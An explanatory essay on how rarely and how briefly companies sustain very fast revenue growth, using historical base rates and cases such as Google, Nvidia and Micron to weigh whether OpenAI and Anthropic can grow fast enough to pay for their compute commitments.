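# How long very fast revenue growth lasts, and what that means for the funding of frontier AI compute

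## What is being measured: revenue, growth and base rates

Hypergrowth is growth that at least doubles a company's revenue within a year. Small start-ups sometimes grow this fast, but companies with more than a billion dollars in annual revenue very rarely do. The current exceptions are OpenAI and Anthropic, which are frontier labs, or companies that train the most capable AI models. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that their combined annualized revenue grew 3.5-fold between the start of 2026 and August. Both have promised to spend far more on computing than their current revenue, so whether they can pay depends on how long the growth lasts.

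Suppose a lab has just tripled its revenue to $20 billion a year. It signs contracts for computing capacity that will cost $100 billion a year three years from now, and it wants to spend no more than half its revenue on computing. Its revenue must then reach $200 billion, ten times the current level, which requires growing about 2.15-fold a year for three more years. If revenue instead grows by half each year, which would be exceptional for almost any other company of that size, it will reach $67.5 billion, less than the contracts alone will cost. How likely is the growth that the contracts require?

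These numbers are invented, but Anthropic faces the same predicament. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports from the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing that its obligations are largely fixed, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments, which had reached $900.9 billion by November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

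### Recognised revenue and run rate

Recognised revenue is the revenue a company books in a stated period under accounting rules. The company books a sale as it delivers the service, regardless of when the customer pays, so a $1,200 annual subscription paid in January adds $100 to revenue in each month of the year. Auditors examine the annual figures, but companies usually publish quarterly figures unaudited. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's figures for the third quarter of 2026 were unaudited.

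A run rate is the revenue from a recent short period, often a month, scaled up to a year. Fast-growing private companies like to publish it because it is more current than recognised revenue, and larger. In *Anthropic's Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*, Peers loosely described annualised revenue as the last month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and complained that this is not exactly what investors need to know.

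A hypothetical firm's sales grow 15% a month. In the three months of a quarter it sells $1.00 billion, $1.15 billion and $1.32 billion (1.3225 before rounding). Its recognised revenue for the quarter is $3.47 billion, and four times that is $13.9 billion. Its run rate, twelve times the last month's sales, is $15.9 billion. Both annual figures are correct, but the run rate is 14% higher because the last month falls one month after the middle of the quarter. The gap is roughly one month's growth, so it is widest when a company is growing fastest. At 5% a month it would be about 5%, and with flat sales there would be no gap.

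Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying usage fees from the last 28 days by 13, which makes 364 days, and adding one month of subscription fees multiplied by 12 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). OpenAI uses a similar method, multiplying four weeks of revenue by 13, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. At the end of October 2026, Anthropic's formula gave $81 billion, while four times its recognised revenue for the quarter to September gave about $68 billion. Part of the gap arises because the run rate uses revenue from October, after the quarter had closed. Anthropic cautions that the run rate is not a forecast, that nobody outside the company has verified it, that holidays can affect it, and that it may include fees from customers whom the company later finds to have broken its usage policies.

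The choice of measure affects the growth rate as well as the size of revenue. Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, a factor of nine. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts its recognised revenue at $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, a factor of about twelve. The run rates compare one January with the next, whereas the recognised figures compare all of 2025 with all of 2024 and so include some of the growth that took place during 2024. Both comparisons are valid, but dividing this month's run rate by last year's recognised revenue overstates growth, because the run rate reflects current sales while last year's total includes earlier months when sales were lower.

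### Gross and net booking

Labs sell part of their output through cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose customers can buy AI models on the same bill as computing capacity. Say a customer pays $100 for a model and the cloud provider keeps $20. Under gross booking, the lab records revenue of $100 and an expense of $20. Under net booking, it records revenue of $80 and no expense. Its profit is the same in both cases, but its revenue is 25% higher under gross booking.

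Accountants choose between gross and net booking by asking which party is the principal in the sale and which is an agent. The principal controls the relationship with the client and is responsible for delivering the product. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), Anthropic regards itself as the principal and books gross, while OpenAI considers net booking more accurate for certain partner sales. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and on the case their teams make to the regulator.

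The two labs' figures differ by more than the $20 in the example. When a customer buys OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, OpenAI counts only its 20% share of the price as revenue, The Decoder reported. A $100 sale through Azure therefore adds $20 to OpenAI's revenue, while a $100 sale through Amazon's cloud adds $100 to Anthropic's. OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20% of its own revenue, but reports revenue before deducting that payment. Anthropic's revenue is therefore all gross, while OpenAI's is a mix of gross and net, so adding the two combines figures measured in different ways.

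A single unnamed source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that booking sales net of cloud partners' share would lower the company's revenue by some 6 to 10%. That would explain only a small part of the $25 billion by which Anthropic's annualised revenue then exceeded OpenAI's. The effect on growth is smaller still. If cloud partners take the same share of a lab's sales every year, its net and gross revenue grow at the same rate. A change in that share distorts growth only slightly: a lab that triples its gross revenue while its net revenue slips from 94% to 90% of gross still grows 2.87-fold on the net measure. Booking methods are therefore a good reason to distrust a ranking of the two labs by revenue, but they give little reason to doubt that both are growing very fast.

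### Growth multiples, compound growth and log growth

Consider a company with revenue of $2 billion in one year, $6 billion in the next and $12 billion in the year after that.

Its growth multiple is revenue in one year divided by revenue the year before: 6 ÷ 2 = 3, and then 12 ÷ 6 = 2. A multiple of 3, written 3×, is the same as growth of 200%, because the increase of $4 billion is twice the original $2 billion. (Headlines regularly turn a tripling into "300% growth", which would be a quadrupling.)

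Compound annual growth is the constant yearly rate that would lead from the first figure to the last. Here it is the square root of 6 (12 ÷ 2), or 2.45×, which is growth of 145% a year. It leaves out changes in the rate along the way, so it doesn't show that growth was slowing in this case.

Log growth is the natural logarithm of the growth multiple. If revenue triples in one year and doubles in the next, log growth is ln 3 = 1.10 and then ln 2 = 0.69. These add up to 1.79, the logarithm of the sixfold rise over both years. Logs are easier to use than multiples for describing a slowdown because they can be added from year to year. "Growth halves" is ambiguous unless it specifies percentage growth or log growth. If a company has just tripled its revenue and its percentage growth then halves, from 200% to 100%, it grows 2× in the following year. If its log growth halves instead, from 1.10 to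 0.55, it grows 1.73×. For a company with revenue of $60 billion, the two readings differ by $16 billion after one year, and the difference compounds.

Growth rates measured over short periods need particular care. Ehsan calculated that Anthropic's run rate rose about 14% in October 2026. Twelve such months in a row would multiply it by 4.8, but extrapolating from one month assumes that the growth lasts, which is the question here. Anthropic warns in its filing that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

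### Base rates and the outside view

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a defined group of past cases, and the group is the reference class. If 200 companies had once tripled their revenue in a year, and 10 of them had at least doubled it again in the next, the base rate of a second year of hypergrowth in that class would be 5%. (These figures are made up; the real ones depend heavily on the size of the companies.)

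The standard collection of base rates for business is *The Base Rate Book*, by three analysts at Credit Suisse (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016). Most of its data go back to 1950, and it includes companies that no longer exist, because a sample of survivors would make lasting growth look more common than it was. The book is organised around a distinction from psychology between the inside view and the outside view. A forecaster who takes the inside view gathers information about the case itself and extrapolates from it with some adjustment. One who takes the outside view asks what happened to others in the same situation. In judging a merger, the first forecaster would think about the strategic fit of the two firms, while the second would start from the fact that about 60% of past deals failed to create value for the buyer.

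By default, people mostly take the inside view, which tends to make them too optimistic. Mauboussin and colleagues described an experiment in which Dan Lovallo, Carmina Clarke and Colin Camerer asked private equity investors to estimate the return on a deal they were considering. The estimates averaged almost 30%. The researchers then asked the investors to recall two similar past deals and write down their returns, which averaged close to 20%. No investor estimated a lower return for the current deal than for the past ones. When given the chance to revise, more than 80% of those who had estimated a higher return than their past deals earned lowered their estimate.

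The outside view is difficult to apply because it requires choosing a reference class. Most cases in a broad class differ from the one being forecast, but narrowing the class to similar cases leaves too few. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer recommended starting with a large, unbiased class and giving more weight to the cases that resemble the present one, while keeping the rest. The trade-off is severe for the frontier labs because, of the thousands of large companies that have published their sales, hardly any tripled them from a base of billions.

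Mauboussin and colleagues argued that how far a forecast should move from the base rate towards the particular case depends on the roles of luck and skill. Past performance is an excellent guide when skill determines the outcome, as with a concert pianist's next piece, but the forecast should stay near the group's average when luck plays a large part, as with a fund manager's next year. Their formula estimates skill as the group's average plus a fraction of the observed result minus that average. This fraction, the shrinkage factor, ranges from 0 to 1, and at 0 the estimate equals the group's average.

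The same arithmetic works for growth. Suppose average log growth in the reference class is 0.10, or roughly 10% a year, and a company has just tripled its revenue, which is log growth of 1.10. With a factor of 0.3, the forecast log growth for next year is 0.10 + 0.3 × 1.00 = 0.40, which means revenue of 1.5 times this year's. With a factor of 0.8, it is 0.90, or 2.5 times. The hypothetical lab with the $100 billion contracts is in serious trouble if its revenue grows 1.5×, but is ahead of schedule for at least a year if it grows 2.5×.

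Much of the disagreement about AI revenue is about that factor. You and Bye describe an outside view, in which products mature and markets fill up, so the labs' growth should fall from 3× a year to 2×, then to 50% and eventually to the 20 or 30% of today's technology giants. They also describe an inside view, in which growth could stay higher because each new level of AI capability may open a new market with its own adoption curve, as coding agents seem to have done in 2026. But they calculated that at 3× a year, the labs' revenue would match the size of the present world economy in about six years, which they do not regard as a reasonable forecast. Growth would therefore have to slow within that time unless the economy changed radically.

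### From revenue to compute, capability and safety

Compute is the computing capacity that labs buy or rent to train models, run experiments and serve customers. Training means running large amounts of data through a network and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Experiments are mostly smaller training runs that test whether a new method is worth using at full scale. Serving customers uses compute each time a model answers. It brings in money straight away and grows with sales, whereas training and experiments are bets on products that do not exist yet, and they take up more of the spending. Anthropic's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, of which most went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

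Revenue pays for compute directly and also attracts investment that pays for more. Rijo reported that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the middle of 2026. More compute allows larger training runs and more experiments, which tend to produce more capable models, although better algorithms also contribute. More capable models sell better, which completes the loop that You and Bye describe. Slower revenue growth should therefore mean slower growth in compute and, after a delay, slower progress in capability, unless investors cover the shortfall or algorithms improve fast enough to make up for it.

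Errors in forecasting growth are expensive in either direction, because data centres take years to plan and build and a lab has to order capacity long before it knows what it will earn. A lab that orders too much may have to pay for capacity it does not use, as some of Anthropic's contracts require. If it orders too little, it must rent more at short notice and at a higher price. Rijo reported that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on such rentals in the third quarter of 2026, and that the company gave this as a main reason for its operating loss that quarter.

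Revenue can also affect a lab's safety budget, meaning the money, staff and compute it gives to making its models safe and testing whether they are. A lab with more revenue can afford a larger safety budget. But revenue also pays for the compute to build more capable models, which may need more safety work, and a lab competing for customers has reasons to put additional money and chips into things other than safety.

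## How often companies have sustained very fast growth

*The Base Rate Book* reports how often large companies grow fast. It covers the 1,000 companies with the highest market value in the world (share price times number of shares) in each year from 1950 to 2015, which together made up about 60% of the value of all listed companies. Mauboussin and colleagues converted sales into 2015 dollars to remove inflation, then calculated growth over one, three, five and ten years, using compound annual rates for the longer periods. They counted a company once for each starting year, which gives about 57,000 cases over one year and 42,000 over ten.

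They then sorted the cases into ten bands by the company's sales at the start of the period, from under $325 million to over $25 billion, with roughly the same number of cases in each. They also gave separate figures for companies above $50 billion. The table below adds up their counts for three of these bands.

| Sales at the start (2015 dollars) | Growth per year | Over 1 year | Over 3 years | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
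|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $325 million | above 20% | 34.1% | 30.2% | 26.7% | 18.2% |
| | above 30% | 23.4% | 19.3% | 15.2% | 7.7% |
| | above 45% | 15.1% | 11.3% | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| $3–4.5 billion | above 20% | 15.1% | 8.7% | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| | above 30% | 7.6% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| | above 45% | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Over $50 billion | above 20% | 8.9% | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0% |
| | above 30% | 3.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
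| | above 45% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic was in the middle band in 2025, with recognised revenue of $4.585 billion, or roughly $3.4 billion in 2015 dollars. Eight of the 4,599 five-year cases in that band grew by more than 45% a year. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $68 billion, or around $50 billion in 2015 dollars, which puts it at the bottom of the largest band. In that band, 32 of 2,484 cases grew by more than 45% in a single year, and none sustained that rate for three years.

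Growth of 45% is still far below hypergrowth. Mauboussin and colleagues group all growth above 45% together, so a company that grew by 50% counts the same as one that tripled. The 4.0% in the middle band is therefore an upper limit on the share of companies that doubled.

An older study, *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003), comes closer to measuring that share. It covers US listed companies from 1951 to 1998, about 2,900 in an average year. It ranks the companies by sales growth and reports the growth rate at various percentiles. For example, only 2% of companies grew faster than the rate at the 98th percentile.

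| Annual sales growth | All companies: median | 90th percentile | 98th percentile | Large companies: median | 90th percentile | 98th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 year | 10.9% | 38.7% | 121.7% | 11.3% | 25.2% | 47.7% |
| Over 5 years | 10.2% | 22.1% | 40.5% | 10.8% | 18.1% | 27.9% |
| Over 10 years | 10.2% | 18.0% | 27.6% | 10.7% | 16.3% | 22.0% |

A little over one company in fifty at least doubled its sales in a year. Among large companies (those whose market value would put them in the top fifth of the New York Stock Exchange), fewer than one in fifty did. The medians are about twice those in *The Base Rate Book*, mainly because Chan and colleagues did not adjust for inflation, which averaged 4% a year, and assumed that shareholders reinvested their dividends, which added about 2.5%.

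Large companies rarely sustain even much slower growth than this for long. McKinsey's *Growing up is hard to do* reports that only one in eight of the world's top 5,000 companies grew by more than 10% a year in the decade before the COVID-19 pandemic. *Sustaining top-line growth* (Cao, Jiang and Koller, 2011) found that in a given year since the mid-1970s, a quarter of large companies had lower sales than the year before, after inflation. The counts in *The Base Rate Book* give almost the same figure, 26%, for a different set of companies and a longer period.

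### Size and the spread of growth rates

In the first table, a company in the smallest band was almost four times as likely as one in the middle band to grow by more than 45% in a year, and almost 12 times as likely as one in the largest. The three bands would have about the same figures under Gibrat's law, which the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed in 1931 and which holds that a company's percentage growth does not depend on its size. Under that law, a company with sales of $50 billion is as likely to double them as one with $50 million.

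Larger companies typically grow more slowly, and their growth rates vary less. Median growth over three years, after inflation, was 11.7% a year in the smallest band, 5.0% in the $3–4.5 billion band and 1.5% above $50 billion. The standard deviation of three-year growth, which is roughly the typical distance of a case from the average, was 40.0% in the smallest band, 11.1% in the $3–4.5 billion band and 10.3% in the largest.

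Nearly all of that narrowing occurs among companies with sales below a few billion dollars. Companies above $50 billion are at least 11 times larger than those in the middle band, yet the spread of their growth rates is almost the same. If a large company's various products and markets rose and fell independently, that difference in size should make the spread no more than about a third as wide. The parts of a large company must therefore rise and fall largely together. Very fast growth becomes rarer above $3 billion mainly because the whole distribution of growth rates shifts down and its upper tail thins out.

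The pattern holds in newer data. Mauboussin and Callahan (2021), in *The Impact of Intangibles on Base Rates*, studied companies in the Russell 3000, an index that covers most of the US stock market, from 1984 to 2020. Their growth rates are not adjusted for inflation. Over five years, median growth was 8.4% a year for companies with sales under $1 billion and 2.9% for those above $100 billion. The standard deviation was 19.8% for the smaller group and 7.4% for the larger.

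Chan and colleagues, however, found that their large companies grew slightly faster at the median than companies in general. They measured size by market value, which is high partly because investors expect a company to grow. The effect of size on the typical company's growth therefore depends on how one measures size, but extreme growth is much rarer among large companies on either measure.

### Whether fast growers repeat

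In the usual version of Gibrat's law, each year's growth is also an independent draw, so a fast year does not make another one more likely. Chan and colleagues tested this by counting the companies that beat each year's median growth rate for several years in a row. By chance alone, half should beat it in the first year, a quarter in both of the first two years, and one in 32 (3.1%) in all of the first five.

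Sales growth persisted more often than chance would predict. On average, 118 of 1,878 surviving companies (6.3%) beat the median growth rate five years in a row, about twice the number expected by chance. Over ten years, 11 of 1,265 did so (0.9%), compared with an expected one or two. The five-year share was higher among technology and drug companies (8.5%), and higher among large companies (7.5%) than small ones (5.2%). This suggests that size makes steady growth easier, though it makes extreme growth rarer.

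Companies with a past streak were also more likely to beat the median again. Of those that had beaten it in each of the previous five years, 63% did so again the next year. Among the companies with such a streak that survived another five years, 13.7% beat the median in all five.

When Chan and colleagues repeated the test with net income, however, 3.0% of companies had a five-year streak, almost exactly what chance predicts. They explain that a company can keep sales growing by cutting prices, entering new markets or offering easier credit, but that doing so tends to reduce its margins, and competitors go after the remaining profit. A lab that increases revenue by charging low prices therefore has less of that revenue left to pay for its compute commitments.

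A company can pass this test even if its growth falls from very fast to ordinary. The median company in the sample grew about 11% in a year, so a company that tripled its sales and then grew by 20% would still be on a streak. The results don't show how likely a company that triples its sales is to triple them again.

Studies that set a higher threshold for growth find that most fast growth fades. In their McKinsey Quarterly article, Cao, Jiang and Koller reported that 44% of the companies that grew faster than 15% a year from 1994 to 1997 were growing at less than 5% ten years later. In *Are High-Growth Firms One-Hit Wonders?* (2015), Sven-Olov Daunfeldt and Daniel Halvarsson studied Swedish firms, most of them far smaller, and found that a firm that had grown very fast over three years was unlikely to do it again. *Forecasting Growth*, a chapter of the investment handbook *Beyond Earnings*,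 concludes that few firms sustain exceptional growth beyond five years.

The companies that do keep growing tend to be in the same few industries. Another McKinsey Quarterly article looked at about 100 of the largest US companies in 17 sectors. From 1994 to 2003, almost a third of them grew faster than the economy and gave shareholders a better return than the S&P 500, but 90% of these were in four sectors. Companies that sustain their growth probably do so partly because their markets are growing.

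### Regression towards the mean

Companies that grow unusually fast in one period will, on average, grow at a rate closer to the mean in the next. This regression towards the mean happens whenever an extreme result is partly due to temporary causes. Mauboussin and colleagues give the example of a student who has learned 80 of 100 facts and whose teacher tests her on 20 of the 100, chosen at random. If she scores 90%, she was lucky with the questions, and the best forecast for a second test is 80%.

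The higher the correlation between growth in one period and the next, the more slowly growth regresses toward the average. This correlation can serve as the shrinkage factor in the formula given earlier. Mauboussin and colleagues calculated it for sales growth from about 55,000 cases and got 0.30, so on average about 30% of a company's lead in growth over other companies carries over into the following year.

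Take a company that grew 45% in a year, when median growth after inflation was 5.8%. It was 39.2 points ahead. Thirty per cent of that is 11.8 points, so the forecast for next year is 17.6%. (This is an average for many such companies, and some of them will speed up.)

Regression towards the median appears both forwards and backwards in time, and it is easily mistaken for the effect of competition. Mauboussin and colleagues ranked about 6,600 companies by their cash return on investment in 2005 and found that the best group's returns fell towards the median over the next decade. When they ranked the companies by their 2015 returns and looked at earlier years, the best group's returns were also closer to the median. Competition cannot explain the second result, so much of the fall after 2005 comes from picking a group for its extreme returns in a single year.

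The 0.30 for sales therefore combines two kinds of fast growth. Growth from a merger or a rebound from a slump drops at once, while growth from a product that is still spreading drops more slowly, as the market fills. Anthropic and OpenAI's growth looks much more like the second kind, so 0.30 may well be too low for companies like them.

The longer periods offer some support for this. Mauboussin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.17 between growth in one three-year period and the next, and 0.19 for five-year periods. If a company's lead shrank to 30% of its size every year, those figures would be about 0.13 and 0.08. So the lead shrinks a lot in the first year, and what is left fades more slowly. Cash returns among makers of consumer staples followed the same pattern. Their one-year correlation was 0.89, which would fall to 0.63 after four years at a constant rate of fading, but the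 actual figure was 0.78.

All of these correlations come from ordinary companies. Before calculating them, Mauboussin and colleagues replaced the top and bottom 2% of growth rates with the values at the cut-offs, a common way to limit the effect of outliers. That is sensible for describing companies in general, but it removes nearly all the information about companies that tripled their sales. Applying 0.30 to a frontier lab therefore means extrapolating beyond the range in which anyone measured it.

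### Survivors, mergers and errors

A ten-year growth rate can be calculated only for a company that lasted ten years, so even *The Base Rate Book*, which includes companies that have since disappeared, has some survivorship bias. About half of all public companies disappear within ten years of listing. In Chan and colleagues' data, the number of companies fell from an average of 2,900 at the start to 1,265 ten years later.

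Chan and colleagues measured survivorship bias by comparing companies that lasted ten years with those that lasted five but not ten. From the sixth year on, the survivors' median sales growth was 10.9% a year, against 8.4% for the others until they left. At the 98th percentile the two groups were almost level, at 37.6% and 36.8%. Studying only survivors therefore overstates the growth of typical companies more than that of the fastest. One likely reason is that most public companies that disappear do so through mergers, and buyers want fast-growing companies as well as failing ones.

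The choice of companies also biases the figures. A company with sales under $325 million can be among the 1,000 most valuable in the world only if investors expect a great deal of it. The smallest sales band in *The Base Rate Book* is therefore full of unusually promising companies, and ordinary small companies grow fast less often than its figures suggest. The book also leaves out companies that have not yet listed their shares, and both OpenAI and Anthropic grew fastest while private.

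Acquisitions are a bigger problem. Mauboussin and Callahan noted in 2021 that the figures in *The Base Rate Book* were not adjusted for them, so the sales a company gains by buying another count as growth. Measuring growth over longer periods does not filter this out. Growth of 45% a year for three years roughly triples sales, and a company can also triple its sales with a single large merger and no growth in the other two years.

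*Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) lists the 25 fastest five-year growth records since 1950 among US companies that began with sales of $2–5 billion in 2025 dollars. Most of these companies grew mainly by acquisition. The fastest, America Online, grew 103% a year from 1997 to 2001 because it merged in early 2001 with Time Warner, whose sales were more than five times its own.

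Chan and colleagues largely avoided this problem by measuring sales per share. If a company doubles its sales by issuing enough new shares to buy a rival of its own size, its sales per share stay the same. But the labs have paid for much of their growth by selling new shares, so their sales per share have grown more slowly than their total revenue. This makes Chan and colleagues' percentiles a somewhat too low standard for judging growth in the labs' total revenue.

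The fastest-growing cases also seem to include plain errors. *The Base Rate Book* lists three cases in which a company with sales of $12–25 billion grew by more than 45% a year for ten years. Growth at that rate multiplies sales by 41, to at least $490 billion, which is slightly more than the 2015 sales of Walmart, then the world's largest company by sales. Such errors hardly affect a median, but they matter when a size band has only a handful of cases of very fast growth. If anything, the errors and the mergers mean that sustained very fast growth without acquisitions is even rarer than the tables show.

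### The newest data, and what a count of zero means

Two updates that Mauboussin and Callahan published in 2026 compare the labs' plans with the historical record. *Bayes and Base Rates* starts from a forecast that OpenAI's sales would rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108% a year. Mauboussin and Callahan found no growth that fast in 18,897 five-year cases of US companies that began with sales of $2–5 billion in 2024 dollars. They then looked at every company that began with at least $6.5 billion, more than 16,400 cases, and none had grown even 72.7% a year. By May OpenAI was forecasting $284 billion for 2030, up from $13.1 billion in 2025, which is 85% a year.

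When something has never happened in N independent cases, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its probability at about 3 divided by N. The 18,897 cases here are not independent, because they come from 2,229 companies and their five-year periods overlap. The period that begins in 1990, for example, shares four years with the one that begins in 1991. Counting each company only once gives a limit of 0.13%, about eight times the 0.016% obtained by counting every case. That is still very low, but it applies to all companies of that size, most of which were growing slowly when the five years began. The probability must be higher for a company that has just more than tripled its sales, but the data contain too few such companies to estimate how much higher.

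Mauboussin and Callahan also calculated that the forecast was about 9.5 standard deviations from the average. They pointed out that growth rates don't follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, which would make the forecast practically impossible. About one company in a thousand grew by 55–60% a year for five years, when a normal distribution would predict practically none, so counts of actual cases are a safer guide here than standard deviations.

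Readers of the February paper asked whether technology companies would make a fairer comparison. In the May update, Mauboussin and Callahan found that software companies starting with $2–5 billion in revenue grew more slowly on average than the full group (5.4% a year against 6.9%), but their growth rates varied more (a standard deviation of 14.7% against 11.1%). They argued that a narrower group cannot help, because the fastest company in any subset is already in the full sample. That is correct about the fastest growth on record, but the wider spread suggests that software companies grow fast more often than companies in general. With only 350 software cases, an estimate of how often would rest on very few companies.

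Growth rates also vary by era. For companies of this size, average five-year growth after inflation was 7.5% a year for periods that began in the 1960s and 2.4% for those that began in the 2010s, roughly in line with the growth of the economy. The spread of growth rates widened, from a standard deviation of 5.4% in the 1950s to 10.2% in the 2010s. Mauboussin and Callahan suggested in 2021 that software and other intangible assets widen the spread, because a company can copy them cheaply when they succeed but can recover little from them when they become obsolete.

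Amazon grew faster than past records suggested it would. In 2016, when its sales were $136 billion, no company with sales above $100 billion had ever grown by about 16% a year for nine years. By 2021 analysts expected Amazon's growth to average 27.6% a year over the six years to 2022. Mergers account for less of the fastest growth than they used to. About a third of the 25 fastest records since 1950 date from this century, and the companies that set them, including Alphabet, Tesla and the payments company Block, owed more of their growth to their own sales than the earlier companies did.

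## Companies that grew fastest from a base of billions

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, looked for companies that had grown as fast as OpenAI planned to. OpenAI was then projecting that its revenue would rise 7.7-fold in three years, from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2028. Epoch AI searched mostly among US companies over the past fifty years and left out growth that came mainly from mergers, the largest distortion in the base-rate tables.

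### From $1 billion to $10 billion

Epoch AI found four companies whose annual revenue grew from less than $1 billion to more than $10 billion in three years. They were Google (2002–2005), Uber (2014–2017), the gas exporter Cheniere Energy (2015–2018) and the vaccine maker Moderna, whose revenue spiked in 2021 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Only Moderna clearly did it faster than OpenAI, whose revenue first passed $1 billion in 2023 and was about to pass $10 billion in 2025.

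The thresholds seem to be in 2024 dollars. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* puts Google's revenue at about $400 million in 2002 and $6 billion in 2005. The 2005 figure is nearly $10 billion in 2024 dollars.

Of the four, only Google had reached $100 billion in revenue by late 2025. Its revenue was growing about 2× a year when it first earned $10 billion, whereas OpenAI's was growing about 3×.

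### From $10 billion to $100 billion

Seven US companies made the next tenfold rise in revenue within about a decade. The only comparable case Epoch AI found outside the US was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ByteDance is privately held, so its figures are less certain.

| Company | Years from about $10 billion to $100 billion | Average growth multiple, if revenue rose exactly tenfold |
|---|---|---|
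| ByteDance | 5 | 1.58× |
| Tesla, Meta | 7 | 1.39× |
| Nvidia, Apple, Amazon | 8 | 1.33× |
| Walmart | 9 | 1.29× |
| Google | 10 | 1.26× |

Epoch AI calculated a median growth multiple of 1.3× a year for the seven US companies. At that rate, a company with $13 billion in revenue would reach $29 billion after three years and $100 billion after almost eight. OpenAI's projection required an average of 1.97× a year. In log growth, that is 0.68 a year against 0.26, or about two and a half times the median for a group chosen for its fast growth.

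The companies followed very different paths, which the averages don't show. Google was doubling its revenue at $10 billion but took the longest of the seven to reach $100 billion, so its growth must have slowed sharply soon after passing $10 billion. Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI companies rely on, grew slowly at first, taking about six years to go from $10 billion to $28 billion, or less than 20% a year. It then more than quadrupled its revenue in two years. In these two cases at least, the growth rate at $10 billion was a poor guide to when the company would pass $100 billion.

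Six of the seven US companies reached $100 billion in revenue in the last fifteen years, and Epoch AI suggested that a trend towards faster growth might help OpenAI. It also pointed out that economic growth could also explain the recent dates, since $100 billion is a smaller share of the economy each year and so easier to reach.

### Doubling in a single year

Epoch AI also looked for companies that already had more than $10 billion in annual revenue, in 2024 dollars, and then more than doubled it within a year. It found three. Revenue at the drug company Gilead Sciences rose from $11 billion in 2013 to $25 billion in 2014 after it launched a new drug for hepatitis C. Cheniere's rose from $16 billion in 2021 to $33 billion in 2022, when natural gas prices spiked. Within two years, revenue at both companies was falling.

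The third company, Nvidia, doubled its revenue two years in a row. Revenue rose from about $28 billion to about $131 billion over the two fiscal years ending in January 2025. Growth then slowed to 65% in fiscal 2026, when revenue reached $215.9 billion, according to Nvidia (2026).

Nvidia's growth has since sped up again, after seeming to slow toward an ordinary rate. In the last quarter of fiscal 2026, its revenue was 73% higher than a year earlier. Nvidia's *Quarterly Results* (2026) show revenue of $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, up 106%. For the quarter to late October, Nvidia reported $115.8 billion, up 103%.

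Nvidia expects about $130 billion in revenue in the current quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That would bring fiscal 2027 revenue to about $424 billion, or 1.96 times the year before, just short of hypergrowth. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that the current quarter contains an extra week, without which the year's multiple would be about 1.92. On the other hand, the forecast assumes no sales of data-centre computing products to China.

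If Nvidia meets its forecast, its revenue will have grown about 15-fold in four years, or nearly 2× a year. Over the last three of those years, it will have grown about sevenfold, from roughly $60 billion. That starting point is about $47 billion in 2015 dollars, slightly below the top size band in *The Base Rate Book*. No company in that band had sustained growth of 45% a year for three years up to 2015. Nvidia expects growth of about 75% in fiscal 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Its revenue would then be around $740 billion.

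Micron, which makes memory chips, had a larger single-year jump in 2026 than any on Epoch AI's list. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) reports that Micron's revenue rose from $37.4 billion in fiscal 2025 to $133.2 billion in fiscal 2026, a growth multiple of 3.6×. Its revenue in fiscal 2023 was $15.54 billion (Micron, 2024), so it grew 8.6-fold in three years. That was faster than the 7.7-fold rise OpenAI had projected, and from a slightly higher base. Less than a year earlier, Epoch AI had found no example of such growth.

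The starting year makes Micron's record look better than it is. The memory business is cyclical, and fiscal 2023 was a slump in which the company lost $5.8 billion, according to StorageNewsletter's *Micron* (2024). Measured from fiscal 2025, a much better year, Micron's growth still has no equal among Epoch AI's cases. Its South Korean rival SK hynix also grew very fast. In the quarter to September 2026, SK hynix's revenue was 104.6 trillion won (about $78 billion), 4.3 times that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *SK hynix smashes records in Q3 revenue, profit amid global AI boom* (2026).

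### What drove the growth, and what came after

Whether very fast growth lasted has depended largely on what caused it. The table leaves out companies that qualified only by reaching $100 billion, because they had to keep growing to reach it.

| Company and period | Main cause | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna, 2021 | Pandemic | Sales fell once the emergency had passed |
| Cheniere, 2022 | Spike in gas prices | Decline within two years |
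| Gilead, 2014 | One new drug | Decline within two years |
| Cheniere, 2015–2018 | US natural gas boom | Slower growth until the 2022 spike |
| Uber, 2014–2017 | Widening adoption | Slower growth |
| Google, 2002–2005 | Widening adoption | Slower growth, to over $100 billion |
| Nvidia, fiscal 2024–2025 | Widening adoption of AI | 1.65×, then about 1.96× |
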